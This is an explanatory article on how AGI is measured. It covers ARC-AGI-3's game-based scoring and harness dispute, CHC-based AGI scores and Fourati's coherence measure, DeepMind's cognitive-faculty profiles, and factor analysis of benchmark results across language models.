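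This defence works only if the general-purpose models had not been prepared for the test, and the foundation itself doubts this. The software presents each puzzle as a grid of digits, and its instructions don't explain which colour each digit stands for. Yet when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, though it doesn't show that it included the private puzzles.

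A model can do well on the private puzzles without having seen them. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, most private ones would resemble something the model had already practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". The models' skill would then have come from large amounts of training data, which is the problem the puzzles were meant to avoid.

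One way to check is to test whether a model that has inferred a rule can apply it across closely related tasks, as *PotARCin* (2026) does with ARC-AGI-1. A person who understands the 3-by-3 puzzle above could also spot a mistake in someone else's answer to it. A model that produces the right grid but fails at such variations probably hasn't learned the rule in the sense Chollet had in mind.

### Games without instructions

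The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but they don't explain what winning involves or what the keys do.

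In the game tu93, the player finds a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover by experiment which shape they control, where it needs to go, and what happens when it meets a guard. In the foundation's tests, nine of the thirteen people who tried the game finished all nine levels.

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. To keep the games varied, the designers checked for pairs that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics, so that practice on the public set helps less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

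### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player needs to finish each level, compared with a human baseline. An action is a move that goes to the game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count, however long it takes. The formula is:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, the scores come out as follows:

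| Agent's actions | Calculation | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | (10/8)² = 156% | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | (10/10)² | 100% |
| 20 | (10/20)² | 25% |
| 100 | (10/100)² | 1% |

Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error more heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a person on a level, so in an official run the agent with 100 actions would have been stopped before it reached that number.

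Later levels count for more, because they combine ideas from earlier ones and are harder to pass by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. A plain average of the level scores would be 65%. Each game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, so this agent could not have scored above 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it took. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

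The formula covers only part of Chollet's definition. It measures experience inside the game but not the experience a model gained in training, which may include many similar games. It also does not count how much reasoning the model does between moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that scores on this version cannot be compared with scores on the first two because the scale is new.

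### What "100% human" means

At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among ten people playing for the first time. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median human's result and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an early guess could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could also finish below 100%, because the old maximum gave no extra credit for levels played especially well.

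Suppose seven people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25 and 40 actions. An agent that needs 24 actions scores 25% if the baseline is the second-best person, who took 12, and 56% if it is the median person, who took 18. The foundation estimated that changing the baseline changed actual scores by only half a percentage point, for people and AI systems alike. But at the time, AI systems were failing almost every level, and a failed level scores zero under either baseline. The change could matter more for a system that finishes most levels.

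The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level. In the public game g50t, only three of 14 people finished, so the baseline for its last level comes from those three.

At launch, the foundation contrasted AI scores below 1% with a human score of 100%. The human score means that at least two people, working independently, finished each game, not that the typical person did. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. Some who didn't finish got most of the way: in bp35, only two of 14 people finished, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels. OpenAI has estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

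The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of method guaranteed the result. According to the post, the designers kept only the games some people could solve, took the baseline only from those who succeeded, and then squared the ratio so that anything slower than the baseline looked very poor. The foundation's claim is true as worded, and it does show that ordinary people can learn these games without training. But the "100%" describes capable players, and many readers will have taken it for the average.

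### From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months

The first AI system to make progress on the games was another small specialised one. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.58% with a simple image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried as many of them as it could. The general-purpose models tested at the launch did much worse on the private games, but their scores then rose quickly. All of these results are for what the foundation now calls its standard harness:

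| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The foundation also ran Astra on a second harness, called the provider adapter, where it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and the cost of the run for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before each move:

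| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

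On the standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort, although it is surprisingly higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Most runs also cost less with more reasoning, probably because working out how a game works helps the model finish it sooner.

Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run on the adapter at maximum effort, and it averaged about 52% fewer per level. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. It now reports an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. Since Astra needed about half as many actions as the baseline, many of its level scores must have hit the 115% maximum, and the test can't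 measure efficiency beyond that point.

In its notes on s5i5, a game where the player extends, shortens and rotates coloured parts by clicking on controls, Astra invented a shorthand for each part's length and the position of its control, then wrote out its plan as a sequence of changes. These notes are hard to explain as memorised solutions, because the model had to record the details of each level as it found them.

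People still cost much less than Astra. Astra's best run on the adapter cost about $340 a game, assuming it covered all 55 games in the set for commercial models. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Which harness is the fair test

The dispute over the two harnesses began before Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described the company's investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 past screens.

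OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old material, it used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

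OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and its article recommends its own software to developers. But the foundation later found a larger effect in its own tests of Astra. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

The foundation bases its case for the standard harness partly on results from tools built for particular games. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without such a tool and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. In bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the tool. The tool contained human insight that suited some games and not others, so a high score with it was little evidence of the model's ability to learn. The foundation also wants every company's models to use the same interface so that their scores are comparable,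 and it believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with that interface.

The Duke example doesn't count against the provider adapter, though, because keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing a long history are general features that developers can use for any long task. The human testers could also use their memories. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and could see only the last 42 screens would probably do badly too. The adapter therefore looks like the fairer test for comparing Astra with people.

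The standard harness is better for comparing models, although it isn't completely neutral. It probably puts a model trained to rely on its private reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that writes everything down. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

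TNW also points out that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so most of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% may come from a better record of the game. This is a guess, because the foundation didn't report separate results for the two features. If it is right, the standard harness was testing memory as much as learning. The foundation now publishes both scores.

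### What a near-perfect score proves

The foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, though some people took the 99.9% as a sign that AGI had arrived. It had warned at the launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, while problems in the world often have neither.

This answer is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, because a few dozen games are a tiny sample of those skills. Learning to run a kitchen or to calm an angry customer also involves exploring and working out what other people want, but unlike the games, these tasks have no clear signal that they are complete.

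The test is therefore more useful for ruling AGI out than for confirming it. A system doesn't meet the definition if it can't learn simple games that ordinary people learn in minutes, but it could learn them and still fail at most other things. The low scores of early 2026 were weaker evidence than they seemed, however, because changing two settings nearly tripled one model's result.

Chollet's definition divides skill by experience, but OpenAI knows far more than anyone else about how much relevant experience Astra had. The foundation's report doesn't discuss whether Astra's training included games made to resemble these. The 25 public games, and free software that runs such games at high speed, would make such training possible. The private games have different mechanics, so practice is less likely to explain the whole result. The action counts show that Astra learns a new game of this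 type in very few moves, but they don't measure how much preparation that took.

The foundation has not named a successor test. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that work on a fourth version had begun and that a fifth was planned. The foundation's September report mentions neither version. It says only that the foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

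## Scores built on theories of human cognition

The ARC-AGI tests concentrate on one ability, learning something unfamiliar. Two groups of researchers instead want to test AI systems on all the abilities that make up human intelligence. Both groups take their lists of these abilities from psychology and compare AI systems with educated adults.

### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests for more than a century. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but some tests are more strongly correlated than others. For example, a person's vocabulary is a better guide to how much history they know than to how fast they can find every letter x on a page. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together across many people, and they treat each group as evidence of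 an underlying ability.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges cognitive abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory, the ability to link two previously unrelated things. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and processing speed, and the top layer is a single general factor. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

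### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the theory into a score for AI systems. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory. They chose ten abilities based on the theory's broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points, so a system with all 100 points would count as AGI:

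| Ability | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding typos; finding the warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | word problems, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic puzzles; planning a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
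| Working memory | adding a number to a list and reversing it; comparing two series of tones | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation, or last weekend's film | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | counting people in a picture; rotating a shape mentally; drawing a diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech; judging which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
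| Speed | copying text against the clock; naming the colour of an image | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule after being told only whether each move was right. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

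More than half of GPT-5's total comes from abilities that people learn at school. It scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities. Those seven include most of what a healthy adult can do without schooling, such as remembering what happened yesterday or noticing that something is missing from a picture.

The equal weights also hide some overlap. A system that can't see or hear loses all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory, because the tests for those 8 use pictures, sounds or both. A text-only system could not score above 72. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 as such a system. It earned both of the working-memory points open to it, so its score of 2 out of 10 mostly reflects its inability to see or hear. A psychologist testing a blind person would omit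 or replace the picture tests rather than count the missing answers as poor memory. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, 12 come from tests that need images or sound.

### What 100% stands for

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. A person grades each task by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Developers can't train a model on the answer key, as they could with a fixed exam, and graders can reword a question if they suspect the model has memorised it. But two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect different people to publish their own estimates.

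The human baseline is also a description rather than a measurement, since Hendrycks and colleagues did not report giving the tests to a sample of people. They say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than a college degree requires. Their examples include evaluating an integral, giving the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many graduates would miss at least one of these. Nobody knows whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%, so it is hard to say how far GPT-5's 57% is below an ordinary educated adult's score.

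### The zero for memory storage

Neither model earned any of the 10 points for storing new long-term memories. Training sets a language model's parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so whatever the model learns in a conversation is lost when it ends unless other software saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

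Developers can work around a model's limited memory by putting a whole codebase or a long record of earlier work into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. They can also let it search for facts it can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't be enough for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest instead adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

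It is unclear how a grader should treat a system that saves notes and reads them the next day. The system could answer a question about yesterday's conversation, as the test requires. But a person with severe amnesia who kept a careful diary could do the same, and nobody would conclude that their memory was normal. This grading problem has become more pressing since 2025, because GPT-6 Astra's best results on ARC-AGI-3 came from software that kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarized a long history. If such records count as memory, the score of zero may already be out of date.

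In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition of AGI still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it is poor evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI now.

### How the total depends on the rule for combining abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which gives the same result as averaging them as percentages. With this rule, a strength in one ability can fully make up for a weakness in another. Other rules allow less of this. Many of them are versions of one formula, the power mean:

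Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

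The choice makes little difference for an even profile and a huge difference for a jagged one:

| Ten scores | Average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| nine at 80, one at 10 | 73 | 70 | 65 | 47 |
| nine at 80, one at 0 | 72 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean in the last row is 0 because it is calculated by multiplying the scores, and one of them is 0. It would still be 0 if the other nine scores were 100 instead of 80.

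Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average makes uneven systems look too general. Human abilities depend on one another, he points out, since people can't reason well about things they can't keep in mind. The weakest part of a complex machine can likewise limit the whole. He doesn't choose a single value of p. His measure is the average of the power mean over every value of p from −1 to 1:

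coherence score = ½ × ∫ Mₚ dp, with the integral running from p = −1 to p = 1

He applied this to the profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues had published, although his total for GPT-5 is 58% instead of 57%:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

On essentially the same test results, then, GPT-5 is either more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way.

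GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero, despite its score of 0 for memory storage, because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the calculation still works. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence score about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues record each ability in whole points out of 10, so their method can't distinguish a score of 1 out of 100 from zero. A difference too small to record could therefore raise the coherence score by half.

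Fourati also recalculated GPT-5's results with its memory storage score raised from 0 to 30 and its other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, while the coherence score given by his formula more than doubles, to about 55%. He presents the large increase as a sensible reward for fixing the worst weakness, but it also means that one new memory feature could look like a leap toward AGI. The coherence score also depends on the range of p. Averaging only from 0 to 1, which is no less natural, would give GPT-5 about 45%.

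Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves and the percentage of the way to human ability are different scales. The match also depends on which test is chosen, since GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU.

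The right value of p depends on what the score is for, so no calculation can determine it. A system meant to do a colleague's job for a year needs to remember last week, but a translator's assistant may not. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no memory storage could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

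Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, leave out the total altogether. Their framework of March 2026 also has ten parts, which they call faculties, but the list is different. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching strategies

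The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

Burnell and colleagues do not treat mathematics and literacy as separate faculties, although these gave GPT-5 20 of its 57 points under the other framework. They also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but still want evaluators to measure it. They do list metacognition, attention and social cognition separately. Both groups used the psychology of human intelligence to produce a list of ten items, and the differences between the lists suggest that the choice of items isn't settled by the science. One reason for the differences is that Burnell and colleagues used laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models as well as correlations between test scores.

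The proposed evaluation has three steps:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate a particular ability, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. They should also stay private, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
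3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, and show the ten percentages side by side.

A system might score in the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition, and the profile shows both figures without averaging them. Unlike the earlier score, these figures have a clear meaning in human terms, since the 50th percentile is the middle of a sample of real people.

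Burnell and colleagues highlight three profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some tasks that most people can manage. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing a conclusion.

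A system with the middle profile is at the median on every faculty, so it outperforms half the sample on each one, but not the same half each time. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and every two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. Only about 9% of people would then be below the median on all ten faculties, and the system would outperform only those people on all ten. By the same calculation, only about 9% of people are above the median on all ten. Most people would therefore not qualify as "human-level on all ten faculties", yet most would still outperform a system with the middle profile on at least one faculty.

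The profile also doesn't remove the problem of combining scores. Requiring a system to pass the median on all ten faculties means judging it by its weakest one, which is the strictest version of the power mean. The evaluator also has to combine the results of different tasks into one score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues mention several ways to do this without choosing one.

The framework is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of imaginary systems and say that existing tests are not good enough to produce profiles of real ones. Many of these tests are public, so models may have been trained on the questions, and the tests leave large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

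### What the contest produced

Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle held a contest to fill these gaps. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

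One of the four overall winners was GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). GAUGE's designers work for the company. They tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual questions to see how well each model judged its own confidence and whether it declined to answer when unsure.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, explains that bets are another way to look for this gap. A model's stated confidence may have no effect on what it does, but its bets show the confidence it acts on. For example, if a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $3, a model trying to maximize its winnings should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

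zxsimon and a partner won a category prize for Turn Bench, a set of simple games that test executive functions. In one kind, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, the model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

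The second kind is a battle between two teams of three creatures, in which the player has to discover which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a winning match on its third turn but then retested the losing ones. By the time it settled on the winning match, the rules had reversed, and it didn't look for a new one. zxsimon attributes the failure to both weak working memory and inflexibility. This may well be right, but a failure with two causes also shows how hard it is to build a task that isolates one faculty, as the framework requires.

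These games reveal failures that exam scores would miss, but they are still a long way from what Burnell and colleagues asked for. The battle games were compared against five people, all of whom found them trivial, and anyone can play the games online. zxsimon also doubts that one set of instructions brings out a model's full ability, and says that Turn Bench doesn't establish that its scores predict performance in real use. The contest has supplied promising tasks for the first step of the evaluation, but the second step needs large human samples that a month-long competition could hardly provide.

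### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Both frameworks assume that a test of some ability in people also tests that ability in an AI system. Psychologists have a name for the property this requires, measurement invariance, and a definition:

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

X is the test score, θ is the ability the test is meant to measure, and G is the test taker's group. The equation means that two test takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test in difficult English fails this condition because it underrates people who are good at mathematics but still learning English. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues report checking whether the condition holds when the groups are people and AI systems.

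There is good reason to doubt that it would succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing but zero on a letter test that includes guessing the missing letter in "do_r". A person who couldn't do that would be unlikely to write a clear paragraph, but GPT-4 can, because language models receive text in chunks that are often whole words and don't see the individual letters. The letter test measures a basic part of literacy in people, but in GPT-4 it mostly measures a side effect of how text is divided into chunks.

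A perfect score on a test of short-term recall is evidence of memory in a person but not in a language model. A person who repeats back a list of digits has to hold them in mind after hearing them, whereas a language model still has the digits in its context window when it answers, so it can copy them.

The way people's abilities divide up may not carry over to AI systems either. CHC theory is based on differences between people, and factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree. A list of abilities based on the theory can therefore leave out some that people share but AI systems lack. For example, almost every adult can tell an instruction from their employer apart from one that happens to appear in a document they are reading. An intelligence test for people doesn't need to include this, but AI systems often get it wrong.

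Hendrycks and colleagues follow research on human cognition and split memory into working memory, long-term storage and retrieval, which together make up 30% of their AGI score. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty, because they think the division between short-term and long-term memory reflects the human brain and may not apply to AI. If they are right, a system with one poor memory mechanism could lose points three times for the same fault on the Hendrycks score.

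The objection matters more when a system succeeds than when it fails. Whether GPT-5 can recall yesterday's conversation doesn't depend on what the test measures, and a system that fails at things most adults can do doesn't match an educated adult, regardless of why it fails. Burnell and colleagues rely on this when they say that falling behind people on any faculty would show a lack of human generality. But a good score, as with the bar exam, is weaker evidence about untested abilities in a machine than in a person. Burnell and colleagues say that the link between these faculties and practical performance still needs to be demonstrated.

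Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence about what these tests measure in AI systems. If a test depends on memory, shortening a model's context window or switching off its saved notes should lower the model's score on that test but hardly change its score on a vocabulary test. Researchers can also compare the scores of many AI systems to see whether the tests form the same groups as they do in people.

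### A definition without a human comparison

Michael Timothy Bennett avoids these problems by leaving people out of the definition. In a 2025 overview of AGI research, he treats intelligence as the ability to adapt and defines AGI as an "artificial scientist". The abilities it needs are therefore the ones research requires. Being unable to tell which of two notes is higher matters only if the system's research involves sound, but forgetting the results of its own experiments would seriously hinder its work.

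A test could give the system something unfamiliar to investigate, allow it a limited number of experiments, and then check its predictions about new cases. The score would be its accuracy after that number of experiments. The test wouldn't need a human sample, and it wouldn't matter whether the system's memory or attention resembled a person's.

Supporters of human comparisons reply that humans are the only generally intelligent creatures anyone has studied in detail, so a list of abilities drawn from them at least describes something that exists. They add that "scientist" is also a human occupation, and that the definition doesn't fix how good a scientist the system must be or in how many fields. The tester would have to decide both, as well as how to weight the problems, which was a difficulty for Legg and Hutter's formula. An absolute score would also be hard to interpret. Most people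 who ask how close AGI is want to know how AI systems compare with people, and they can't learn that from a score of 70% accuracy after 50 experiments until someone tests human scientists on the same problems.

These answers are good reasons to test people alongside machines, but they don't show that machines have the same set of abilities as people. An evaluator could choose tasks that matter for research or daily life, give them to both people and machines, and report the comparison without claiming that either result measures "working memory" or "reasoning". This would keep the human baseline, which doesn't depend on CHC theory or any other account of how the mind is organised. But it wouldn't explain why a system fails, and that explanation is much of what psychology was supposed to contribute.

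## One general ability or many: factor analysis and capability indexes

Researchers can compare the scores of many AI systems on many tests to see which scores rise and fall together, instead of starting from a list of human abilities. If systems that do well on one test usually do well on the rest, a single number might describe how capable each system is. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single number can describe a person's ability in the same way.

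### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one underlying ability, which he called g for general intelligence, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that the pattern holds across cultures and populations, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. When researchers built different sets of tests independently and calculated g from each, the results correlated above 0.95.

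A common way to measure the strength of the pattern is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation among test takers as possible, called the first principal component. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share of the variation it accounts for is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With five tests, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in standardized scores if the tests are unrelated, 60% if every correlation between tests is 0.5, and 100% if every correlation is 1. For people, it typically explains between 40% and 60%.

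A large first component doesn't prove that a general ability exists. It may only summarize test scores, as a stock market index summarizes share prices without moving them. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.6, even though nobody has any general ability. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another develop, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it.

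### The same pattern in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in AI systems. According to Krakauer, they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They interpreted it as achievement, not intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill) from fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). Ilić and Gignac thought the models' results fitted crystallized intelligence and found little evidence of the fluid kind. Their study predates the models that reason at length before answering.

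Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers rarely test a model on every benchmark, so 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis, which cover general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these 19 models' scores.

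Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes a wider collection of benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing games. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, a much smaller share than in the narrower collection.

| Test takers | Tests | Share of variation |
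|---|---|---|
| People | many different sets | usually 40–60% |
| 591 language models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| 19 language models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Language models with at least 8 scores (Epoch AI) | benchmarks from 2023 onward | about half |

The share depends on which tests and models the researchers include. Krakauer's 90% is much higher than the human figure, but it comes from five text-based tests of academic and programming skills, which are more alike than the tests psychologists usually combine.

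The size of the general factor also doesn't measure how capable any model is, because taking 30 points off every score would leave all the correlations unchanged. Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every model shares, such as GPT-4's and GPT-5's inability to store new memories, just as it can't detect an ability that all people share.

### How release dates inflate the correlations

AI companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models tend to be better at everything. This alone can create a strong correlation between scores on unrelated tests. Suppose four models from 2020 have these scores on two tests: 20 and 20, 20 and 30, 30 and 20, 30 and 30. Four models from 2025 have the same scores plus 60 points on each test. Within each year, a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other, so the correlation is zero, but across all eight models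 it is 0.97.

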